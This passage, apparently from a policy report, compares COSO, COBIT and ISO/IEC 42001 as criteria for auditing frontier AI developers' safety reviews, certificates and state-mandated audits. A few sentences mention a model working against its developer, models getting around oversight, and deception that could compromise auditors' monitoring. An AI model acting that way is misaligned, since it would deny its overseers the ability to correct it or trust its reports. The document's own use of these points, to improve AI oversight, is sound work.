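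COBIT does mention society under EDM01, where one activity is to align the ethical use of information, and its impact on society and the natural environment, with the enterprise's direction, goals and objectives. This wording makes the company's goals the reference point and, as with COSO, the company decides whether public safety is one of them. A frontier developer could also choose to treat its safety framework as an internal policy, since compliance with internal policies is one of the 13 enterprise goals.

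The other way to choose is through design factors, which are features of an organisation that affect which objectives matter most to it. ISACA describes COBIT as a generic framework that each organisation must tailor to its needs. COBIT 2019 has 11 design factors, including strategy, size, risk profile, legal requirements and how the organisation sources its IT. The organisation assesses itself against these factors to set its priority objectives and a target for how well it should perform each one. ISACA's reason for prioritising is that organisations have limited resources and find it hard to do everything at once. Organisations repeat the assessment when their circumstances change.

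COBIT lets each company prioritize its objectives, whereas COSO presumes that all 17 of its principles are relevant. An auditor using COBIT therefore first has to find out which objectives the company prioritized, and why. A frontier developer that judged its risks severe would probably prioritize EDM03, APO12 and MEA04. If it judged them modest, it could rank all three near the bottom and still have followed the method. The auditor needs to examine the company's assessment of itself as well as the resulting controls.

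COBIT 7 addresses AI most directly in this part of the framework. According to Pogorelec, the new edition adds AI risk scenarios to the risk profile design factor and takes account of AI in the one for implementation methods. It also adds design factors for organisational health and data management, and cuts the steps for choosing priorities from four to three. A company that works through the AI scenarios may well give more weight to risk and assurance.

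### ISACA's 2025 white paper on AI

ISACA had already published a white paper on using the framework for AI, *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance* (2025). The paper applies COBIT's domains to the stages of an AI system's life, from design and development to operation and monitoring. At the deployment stage, for instance, ISACA suggests using the BAI domain to ensure that the company tests the system properly and introduces it securely. The paper also sorts AI risks into five categories:

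- ethical usage
- policy and governance
- technology and infrastructure
- operational and organisational
- emerging and strategic

ISACA also puts business value first in its list of six benefits of using COBIT for AI. The list starts with aligning AI with business goals such as efficiency and a positive return on investment, followed by clear ownership of each AI project and then risk. An ISACA article about the paper likewise lists strategic alignment first among its five lessons. Its cautionary example is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate the customer.

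The white paper mainly addresses companies that adopt AI. Its worked example is an online retailer that introduces AI for customer service and has to deal with bias and regulation and maintain the system's performance. *Operationalizing COBIT for AI-Enabled Financial Guidance* (Jensen, 2026), a later article in ISACA's journal, applies the framework to another business use.

ISACA says that COBIT can guide companies that build AI systems in-house, so a frontier developer is within its scope. But an in-house customer service tool poses very different dangers from a frontier model, and ISACA mentions neither capability thresholds nor the use of a model to build weapons in its summaries of the paper. A developer could place such dangers under emerging and strategic risk, but would have to work out the controls itself.

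Some of ISACA's own members wanted more detail, even for companies that adopt AI. In *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* (a set of notes on AI governance materials), the standards committee of ISACA's Tokyo chapter (2025) praised the risk scenarios and the retail example. But it also found that COBIT can seem abstract as guidance on AI, because it covers information technology in general. The committee asked for more specific goals, governance measures and cases at each stage of an AI system's life, and for clearer criteria for adapting COBIT to an organisation's own purposes.

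## What does ISO/IEC 42001 ask for, and what does a certificate show?

COSO and ISACA wrote general frameworks and added advice on AI later. ISO/IEC 42001 is entirely about AI, and a company can hire an outside body to certify that it conforms to the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise their certification, so a customer might take it as evidence that their models are safe.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs part of its work, not for what it makes. For example, a bakery that follows ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has to set objectives for its bread, check whether it meets them and deal with the causes when it doesn't. ISO 9001 does not specify how much salt to use. Likewise, a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must assess and treat its AI risks, but no clause specifies how safe a model has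 to be.

### Requirements, controls and guidance

The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements:

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whose needs and expectations matter, and the scope of its management system |
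| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Plan how to assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set AI objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the risk assessments, risk treatment and impact assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
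| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements and keep improving the system |

Other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, share these clause numbers and titles, so a company that already follows one can include AI in its existing audits and reviews.

Clause 6 matters most for safety. The organisation must assess how each risk could affect individuals and societies as well as itself, which goes further than COBIT's business metrics. It must also design its risk assessments so that repeating them can produce consistent, valid and comparable results. An auditor could test this by asking two of a developer's teams to assess the same model separately. If one team rated the risk low and the other severe, the auditor would have good reason to question the process.

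Annex A is a reference list of controls. The organisation first decides which controls its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not left out any it needs. ISO/IEC states that the list is not exhaustive, so the organisation may have to add controls of its own.

Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control in Annex A. ISO/IEC labels both annexes normative, which makes them part of the standard proper, but Annex B is less binding. Annex A uses "shall" where Annex B generally uses "should", according to lecture slides in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*. The organisation must consider the guidance but may carry out a control in another way.

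### Leaving a control out

An organisation writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation considers necessary and justifies what it includes and excludes.

Suppose a travel agency answers customers with a chatbot bought from a supplier. The agency never trains or alters the model, so it excludes control A.7.6, on data preparation. In its statement of applicability, the agency explains that it prepares no data for the chatbot, that it found no need for the control in its risk assessment, and that no outside rule requires the control. The agency keeps A.10.3, on suppliers, because a supplier's mistake could still affect its customers.

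That exclusion is justified. The high cost of data preparation would not be a sufficient reason on its own. RiskProfs, a training company, warns against excluding a control only because it is difficult, expensive or inconvenient.

A frontier developer trains its own models, so it could hardly use the agency's reason. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also allows an organisation to exclude control objectives for specific AI systems, as long as it documents why. A developer might apply the deployment controls to the model it sells but not to a research version that only its own staff use. An auditor therefore needs to check which systems each control covers, because a control can appear in the statement without applying to the model the auditor is concerned about.

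### The 38 controls

Annex A groups its controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10. RiskProfs counts 38 controls, and the control titles in a crosswalk by NIST, the US standards institute, agree with that count. NIST's document matches its own AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. In slightly shortened form, the controls are:

| Objective | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
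| A.2 Policies related to AI | 3 | AI policy; alignment with other policies; review of the AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; reporting of concerns |
| A.4 Resources for AI systems | 5 | Resource documentation; data; tooling; system and computing resources; human resources |
| A.5 Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | Assessment process; documentation of assessments; impact on individuals and groups; societal impacts |
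| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Objectives for responsible development; processes for responsible design and development; requirements and specification; documentation of design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; technical documentation; event logs |
| A.7 Data for AI systems | 5 | Data for development and enhancement; acquisition; quality; provenance; preparation |
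| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | System documentation and information for users; external reporting; communication of incidents; information for interested parties |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes for responsible use; objectives for responsible use; intended use |
| A.10 Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Allocating responsibilities; suppliers; customers |

Ten of these controls relate most directly to safety reviews, evaluations and escalation. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could apply them as follows.

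**Impact assessment (A.5.2 to A.5.5).** The company sets up a repeatable process for finding and dealing with the tool's effects on people (A.5.2). It documents each assessment (A.5.3), including, according to RiskProfs' summary, who is affected, what the company assumed and what it decided to do. It considers effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4), such as a qualified applicant whom the tool rejects or older applicants whom it ranks lower. It also considers effects on society (A.5.5). For instance, if most large employers bought the same tool, people it ranked badly might struggle to find work anywhere.

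A frontier developer would probably classify a mass-casualty attack under control A.5.5. Excluding A.5 from its statement of applicability would not remove the duty to assess such impacts, because clause 6.1.4 also requires an impact assessment and a developer can exclude only controls.

**Verification and validation (A.6.2.4).** Verification checks whether the company built the tool to its specification, and validation checks whether the tool suits its purpose. The tool might pass verification because it reads CVs in all five languages listed in the specification, but fail validation because it ranks fluent writers above good engineers. NIST matches this control to at least ten items in its own framework, including the decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead and a demonstration that the system is safe and its remaining risk is tolerable. The documents overlap in subject,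 but the matches don't make NIST's more demanding wording part of ISO/IEC 42001.

**Deployment (A.6.2.5).** The company plans how it will deploy the tool and what requirements the tool must meet first. RiskProfs lists approvals, release criteria, checks on the environment where the tool will run, and plans for returning to the previous version.

**Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6).** After launch, the company watches for failures, misuse, security threats and changes in performance. If applicants began hiding text in their CVs to improve their ranking, this monitoring should detect it. NIST also matches the control to retiring old systems safely.

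**Event logs (A.6.2.8).** The tool records what happens while it runs, so an investigator can later trace how it came to reject a particular applicant in May.

**Reporting of concerns (A.3.3).** The company gives people a way to report concerns about its AI. According to RiskProfs, the process should explain how to submit a concern and how the company will investigate, escalate, resolve and document it. An engineer who thinks the tool penalises career breaks would use this channel.

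**Communication of incidents (A.8.4).** The company plans how and when to tell affected parties about an incident. This control belongs to the objective on information for interested parties, so the company could satisfy it by notifying customers promptly, even if it never told its own board. The standard also requires top management to assign someone to report to top management on how the management system performs, but those reports may not cover every incident.

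These descriptions contain more detail than an auditor can require. RiskProfs calls its explanations practical summaries and advises anyone conducting a formal audit to consult the official standard. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, the life-cycle controls leave many details undefined. An auditor who finds no rollback plan should therefore check whether the company's own procedures require one before calling its absence a nonconformity.

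### What the organisation decides for itself

Under clause 4.3, an organisation must "determine the boundaries and applicability" of its AI management system and document the result. It must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, who include anyone its decisions affect. But the organisation decides which of those requirements the system will address.

If the scope covers only part of a company, ISO/IEC 42001 defines top management as the people who direct that part. At a developer that certified only its business products, the leadership requirements could fall on the head of the business products division and not on the chief executive, who might decide when to train the next model.

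The organisation also decides which risks are acceptable. Clause 6.1.1 requires it to keep risk criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but does not specify them. One developer could refuse to release a model that gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another could accept modest help. Both could conform if they wrote down their criteria, applied them and had the designated managers approve the remaining risk.

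ISO/IEC defines effectiveness similarly, as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The AI policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement, but it need not include a promise to hold back a dangerous model. A safety framework with clear thresholds requires more in this respect than ISO/IEC 42001.

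ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible because it has to work for both a travel agency and a company that trains frontier models, and a single risk limit would suit neither.

### Intended use and general-purpose models

Clause 6.1.1 also requires the organisation, when determining its risks, to take into account its own circumstances, "the domain and application context of an AI system" and the system's intended use.

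This works well for the recruitment tool because its domain is hiring and its users are employers, so the company can list whom it might harm if it goes wrong. A general-purpose model has no single domain. One customer translates menus with it, another checks contracts and a third plans chemistry experiments. The developer may not know about any of these uses when it assesses the model, and could describe the intended use only as something like "lawful tasks of all kinds".

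Intended use is also a poor guide to the worst dangers, because no developer intends its model to help design a pathogen. The danger depends on what the model can do and who has access to it, which is why safety frameworks start from capability thresholds. Two models with the same intended use could pose very different risks if one is much better at biology.

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the impact assessment to cover the consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse". A developer can hardly call biological misuse unforeseeable if its own safety framework has a threshold for it. The clause also covers the consequences of developing a system, so the assessment can be done before release.

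A developer could make the approach fit by treating almost every use as foreseeable and running capability evaluations to find the dangerous ones. It would have to choose the capabilities, tests and thresholds itself, because the life-cycle controls don't specify them. A model that worked against its own developer would be even harder to fit, since nobody would be misusing it. The developer would have to treat this case as a consequence of development or deployment.

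Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI risk management standards are less applicable to frontier models because standards bodies designed them before the era of general-purpose AI and update them less often than developers update their safety frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 came out three months after Anthropic's first safety framework, but its approach to risk still suits a system with a known use better than one that can be used for almost any task.

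### What developers' certificates cover

CEPA, a think tank on European and US policy, says that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Private certification bodies award the certificates, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. According to CEPA, a certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but doesn't guarantee, for example, that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

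How much a certificate shows also depends on its scope. According to CEPA, the certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations. One Microsoft page ties certification to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, assistants for office work. Another announces certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, which offers AI models to software developers.

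OpenAI describes a broader scope on its *Security & privacy* page, where it says its management system covers "consumer and business AI products and models" in its roles as an AI producer and AI provider. The page also displays a certification badge. ISO/IEC counts developers, testers and evaluators among AI producers, so the scope plausibly includes training and evaluating models. However, the roles don't show which activities a certifier examined, and OpenAI mentions neither training nor internal deployment in its statement.

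Customers cannot easily find the missing details on OpenAI's other compliance pages. *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products each audit covers, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to the *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certifications for security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

It is also unclear how the safety framework relates to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards that include ISO/IEC 42001, but does not claim that a certifier has checked the framework against the standard. By contrast, it cites ISO 27001 certification as part of the evidence for OpenAI's security controls. The framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that result from a model getting around oversight.

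Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the certification body Schellman had certified its AI management system. According to Anthropic (2025), the system includes processes for designing, developing and deploying AI and for testing and monitoring it, which suggests that the certificate covers some development. However, the announcement does not give the certificate's scope and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate itself. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's API, lists ISO/IEC 42001 and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products. Neither source shows whether the certificate covers consumer products, training or internal use.

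Anthropic also says that the certification "builds on" existing work that includes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* presents such certifications as independent validation of the company's risk frameworks. Neither statement establishes that Schellman checked the policy's capability thresholds. A certifier could find a management system in order without judging whether a threshold was set at the right level.

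The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records an ISO/IEC 42001 entry that Anthropic created or renewed in October 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy four months later, so the entry doesn't show that anyone has audited the current version.

Training may fall within the scope of both companies' certificates, with better evidence for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Neither company's public statements confirm that the scope includes internal deployment or the safety framework. An auditor should ask for the certificate, the documented scope and the statement of applicability, and check whether they cover the model and activity in question. If they do, the certificate is useful evidence that the developer has a working process for assessing risks and assigning responsibility, but it does not show that the developer was right to release a particular model.

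### Adoption in Europe

CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. The European edition keeps the international text unchanged. The rules of CEN and its sister body CENELEC require their members, the national standards bodies, to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards by September 2026. The standard remains voluntary for companies, and those that follow it must meet the same requirements as before.

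In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published a separate quality management standard, drafted as *prEN 18286*, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CEPA explains that it focuses on how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no such presumption, and CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards.

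The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as selecting job applicants, so a general-purpose model can pose severe risks without being high-risk in the Act's sense. The EU has a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The code calls for a safety and security framework, and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its own.

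## How does each catalogue say its controls should be tested?

COSO asks managers to evaluate their own controls, ISACA supplies metrics and a rating scale for COBIT, and ISO/IEC 42001 depends on regular audits by the company and by outsiders. None of the three catalogues gives an auditor full test instructions, so the auditor still has to decide which records to inspect and what would count as a failure.

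### COSO's evaluations

Under COSO's principle 16, a company checks whether its controls are present and functioning. It can use ongoing evaluations built into daily work, separate evaluations done from time to time, or both. COSO expects the evaluators to understand what they are evaluating and the company to adjust how often it checks according to the risk. COSO sets no sample sizes. In a US financial audit, the detailed test methods come from the PCAOB's standard.

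Emett applies principle 16 to generative AI in COSO's 2026 guidance. A system's accuracy can decline so gradually that ongoing monitoring misses it, so Emett also suggests separate tests on historical and hypothetical data, sessions in which independent reviewers challenge the system, and simulated attacks. The guidance lists five ways to validate an AI system's work:

- human review, which can mean redoing all of the work or checking a sample of exceptions
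- performance tests on a chosen set of cases, including unusual ones
- comparison with other models or with a fixed benchmark algorithm
- continuous monitoring of outputs for anomalies, with thresholds that reflect the risk
- independent review or certification by a third party

A frontier developer could use several of these methods on a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Specialists could read a sample of the conversations the filter let through, testers could run it on requests it should block, and an outside laboratory could repeat the test. Emett lets the company choose which methods to combine and sets no minimum.

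Principle 17 covers what the company does with the results. Emett recommends a log of each problem, its root cause, the correction and the follow-up tests. An auditor can easily start by picking a problem that the company marked as fixed and testing it again.

Emett also sets out what evidence a company needs when its managers rely on AI output to show that a control over financial reporting works. If an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, a manager who approves the entries after looking only at the system's output is relying on it, but not if an employee redoes the matching for a sample and documents the review. A company that relies on the output should record the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

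The rule would suit a developer that uses one model to grade another's answers in a safety test. If the release committee sees only the grades, it is relying on the grading model. An auditor would want to know that model's version and prompt, since a small change to either could move a score across a threshold.

Emett's most radical suggestion is that "the very definition of a 'control failure' may need to evolve". Because generative AI is probabilistic, a company might replace a single pass-or-fail test with acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and bias. Ranges make sense for the filter, because no filter blocks everything and the test should measure how much it misses. They make much less sense for a required approval, which someone either gave before the release or did not. Management would choose the ranges, so an auditor would need to check how it chose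 them as well as whether the system stayed within them.

### COBIT's metrics and ratings

An auditor can count COBIT's example metrics, but ISACA generally leaves the target to the company.

COBIT 2019 also has a scale for rating how well a company performs a process:

| Capability level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company lacks basic capability and may not achieve the purpose of the process |
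| 1 | It more or less achieves the purpose through an incomplete, loosely organised set of activities |
| 2 | It achieves the purpose through a basic but complete set of activities |
| 3 | It has a well-defined process and uses the organisation's shared resources |
| 4 | It also measures the performance of the process in numbers |
| 5 | It uses those measurements to keep improving |

An assessor can also rate how far the company has achieved a level. More than 85% counts as fully achieved, 50% to 85% as largely, 15% to 50% as partially, and anything lower as not achieved.

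These ratings help managers decide what to improve, but they can hide the most important failure. If an assessor only counted activities, a company that carried out 19 of 20 would score 95%, or "fully achieved", even if the missing one was the safety approval. COSO's rule is stricter because strength elsewhere does not compensate for a major deficiency.

The *IT Assurance Guide*, which ISACA's affiliate the IT Governance Institute published in 2007 for COBIT 4.1, is closer to what an auditor needs because it gives test steps for each control objective. The auditor first tests the control's design, then tests whether the objective was achieved in practice, and finally documents the impact of any weakness. The methods are much the same as those the PCAOB ranks. The guide predates both COBIT 2019 and modern AI, so an auditor who borrows its method has to write new steps for the current objectives.

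In 2024, ISACA returned to publishing audit tools with its *Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit*, a library of controls for auditors who assess AI systems. The toolkit is separate from COBIT, so a company can follow COBIT without using it.

### ISO/IEC 42001's audits

Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 explains how to carry out controls, not how to test them, but an auditor can turn some of its guidance into questions.

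Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The audits must check whether the management system meets the standard's requirements and the company's own, and whether the company has put it into practice effectively. The company sets the criteria and scope of each audit, chooses auditors who can be objective and impartial, and reports the results to the relevant managers.

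A company that wants a certificate also needs an outside audit in two stages. In stage 1, the certification body reviews the documents and decides whether the company is ready. In stage 2, it checks whether the system works in practice, through interviews, observation and samples of records. It then returns, normally once a year, for surveillance audits that each cover only part of the system. The certificate expires after three years, and the certification body carries out a fuller recertification audit before then.

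The general rules for certifying management systems come from ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including how competent their auditors must be and how long audits should take. These requirements should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable.

### One control under three approaches

Suppose a developer requires a named officer to sign a safety decision before any model is released. It released six models last year. The officer signed five of the decisions before launch, but signed the sixth two days after the model went live.

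An auditor should start with the deployment logs and look for a signed decision for each release. Starting with the signed decisions would miss any release that nobody approved, because it would have no form in the file. With only six releases, the auditor can check them all instead of sampling.

| Approach | What the auditor would inspect | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| COSO | The officer's authority and competence, whether anyone can overrule her, all six decisions and the launch times | The control failed in operation once. If the deficiency is major, the company cannot call its internal control effective |
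| COBIT | The release procedure, test results, sign-offs and the share of releases approved on time | Five out of six releases, or 83%, met the rule. The process may still receive a high capability rating |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The scope, statement of applicability, release procedure and records of deployment | The company broke its own procedure, which is a nonconformity. An isolated case would probably be minor |

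Under the certification rules, a company with a minor nonconformity can receive a certificate if the certifier accepts its plan to correct the problem. If the nonconformity is major, meaning that it casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, the certifier must verify the correction before the company can receive a certificate. If the sixth model was outside the certificate's scope, the certifier might never see the late signature.

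The COSO auditor would probably take the lapse most seriously, because that auditor judges severity by what could have gone wrong in those two days. But the severity also depends on the objective that management set. A late signature is a small problem if the objective was to keep a record of every decision, but if it was to stop dangerous models from reaching users, the control was missing when the company needed it.

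The auditor should also check that each signed decision refers to the version of the model that the company released.

### When are criteria suitable?

Outside a financial audit, an accountant may carry out an attestation engagement, which means giving a conclusion about something someone else is responsible for, such as a company's compliance with a law. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* allows this only if the criteria used to judge the subject are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. ICAEW has similar requirements.

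If the criteria are too vague for competent people to reach broadly similar results, the accountant should decline the work. This applies even to a review, which is less thorough than a full examination.

Criteria that expert groups develop through due process, including public comment, ordinarily count as suitable. If a company or industry group skipped this process, its criteria need to be checked against the four attributes. An AI developer's safety framework would usually need this check.

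COSO has a head start here. The Journal of Accountancy's *A New Look at the Attestation Standards* (2001) explained that the standards specifically acknowledged COSO's criteria as suitable for internal control over financial reporting. That acknowledgement does not extend to AI safety. For an audit of safety at a frontier developer, the catalogues would fare roughly as follows:

| Attribute | COSO | COBIT | ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A |
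|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fair. It covers oversight and authority but not model safety | Fair. It covers testing and release, mainly to serve business goals | Good. It covers AI's effects on people and society |
| Objectivity | Fair. Management sets the objectives | Fair. The company ranks its own priorities | Fair. The company sets the scope and the acceptable risk |
| Measurability | Poor. Broad principles leave much to judgement | Good. Many activities produce records that an auditor can check | Fair. It calls for specific processes and documents but leaves their content open |
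| Completeness | Poor. It has no tests or limits for dangerous capabilities | Poor. It has the same gap, and a company may accept known faults | Poor. It covers more of an AI system's life but has no capability thresholds |

Criteria are suitable only if they have all four attributes, so COBIT's good rating for measurability does not make up for its poor rating for completeness. None of the catalogues is therefore suitable on its own.

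The rules are also changing. The PCAOB took its text from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which has since replaced its own version but kept the same four attributes. The newer standards apply to reports dated May 2017 or later, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In February 2026 the AICPA proposed further revisions, and GAO (2026) commented on them in June. An accountant who audits a developer in 2028 will need to check which version applies.

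### What the state laws require

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require yearly audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An independent third party will audit each developer's compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

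Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may restrict copying or require the auditor to work on its premises.

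The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also contain "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement the requirements and given them enough power. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

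The Illinois Act calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not identify the standards. In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to standards for auditing financial statements, while an examination of legal compliance would fall under attestation standards. The Act also does not require the auditor to be an accountant. The SEC requires managers to judge their financial controls against a suitable framework, but the Act has no equivalent rule, so its auditors have to assess internal controls without being told what to assess them against.

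COSO would be a reasonable choice for part of that work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, expects auditors to look for clear accountability and staff with the authority and resources to do their jobs. It suggests controls such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, documented escalation procedures and periodic internal reviews. COSO's principles on oversight, authority and accountability cover much of this list.

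California and New York do not require audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, included annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, required audits from 2030. According to the California State Assembly, the bill's supporters dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but negotiators later removed it.

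All three states ask developers how they incorporate standards. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Illinois uses the same wording. The RAISE Act amendments from the New York State Senate (2026) call for a detailed description of how the developer handles this.

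The framework and audit provisions in these three laws do not name COSO, COBIT or ISO/IEC 42001. A developer must describe its approach to standards but does not have to adopt a particular one. It could cite ISO/IEC 42001 as an international standard. All three laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so if that framework promises to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an Illinois auditor could treat a breach of the standard as a breach of the Act.

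Redactions could cause trouble for an accountant. The PCAOB's attestation standard requires criteria to be available to the people who use the report, and restricts the report if only certain parties can see the criteria. In Illinois, a developer may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must publish the audit report. If the developer redacts a threshold, outsiders could read that it complied without knowing what the threshold was.

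### Is there time to develop an audit method?

Several technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois bill. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), they argued that mandatory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

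The objection has some force. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates in the short term, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Under the attestation rules, a careful accountant should also refuse to audit against vague criteria, however much time there has been to prepare.

The NYU center replies that developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It adds that the audit is fairly modest because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

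Financial auditing partly supports this reply. The PCAOB issued its first standard for audits of internal control in 2004, two years after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so a law can come before its audit method. But auditors already had criteria in COSO's framework, which was ten years old when the Act passed. Illinois has to wait for both a method and suitable criteria, and the lead time will help with the criteria only if developers write clearer frameworks. The NYU center accepts that some current commitments are too vague to audit, and suggests that the state issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

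The first audits under Illinois law may also have little to examine, because the duties to have a framework and to have it audited start on the same day. An auditor who began in January 2028 could assess the design of the controls, but would need records from earlier frameworks to test how the controls had operated over time.

### Levels of assurance

Even with suitable criteria, two audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. One auditor may spend three weeks reading what the company provides, while another spends a year checking it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear:

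| Level | Typical length | What auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a system, read selected documents and interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, inspect decision records and interview staff across departments | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
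| AAL-3, high | Several years | Have full access to models and review major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on computing hardware | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

The levels apply well to the signed safety decision. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the policy and accept the company's word that it was followed. At AAL-2, the auditor would inspect the release records and check that the tested model matched the one in use. As an example of an AAL-2 conclusion, Brundage and colleagues give confirmation that a company followed its "release gate" for one deployment. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the decision as the company made it, and an AAL-4 auditor would also look for secret releases that bypassed the process.

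Costs rise with the level of assurance, from a very rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

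None of the three catalogues has a comparable scale for how thoroughly an auditor has ruled out deception by the company. The levels also guard against mistaking one system's good result for the whole company's. An auditor might examine a well-protected public product and never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards. But the levels do not supply criteria, which even an auditor with complete access would need.

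Illinois does not specify a level. The access its law grants could support much of the work at AAL-2, but an auditor who read only the main documents might argue that this met the Act's requirements. Readers of the first reports should therefore read the methodology section, which the Act requires, before the conclusion. They should also check the date, because Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its safeguards can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

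## Which controls fit the pre-deployment safety review?

COBIT fits the review best because releasing a model is similar to deploying new software. An auditor would still need to borrow from COSO and ISO/IEC 42001. How much they borrow depends on the developer's review procedure, which differs among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What starts a review

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff will use the agent. An existing model needs a new review if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use it, for instance by publishing its weights. A minor update needs one only if the model has become unexpectedly more capable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, settles doubtful cases. Since OpenAI has announced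 a rewrite of the framework, an auditor should check which version applied on the day of each release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, staff check how much the model has improved after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes its behavior. They repeat the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the model acceptable. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate governance body accepts the remaining risk.

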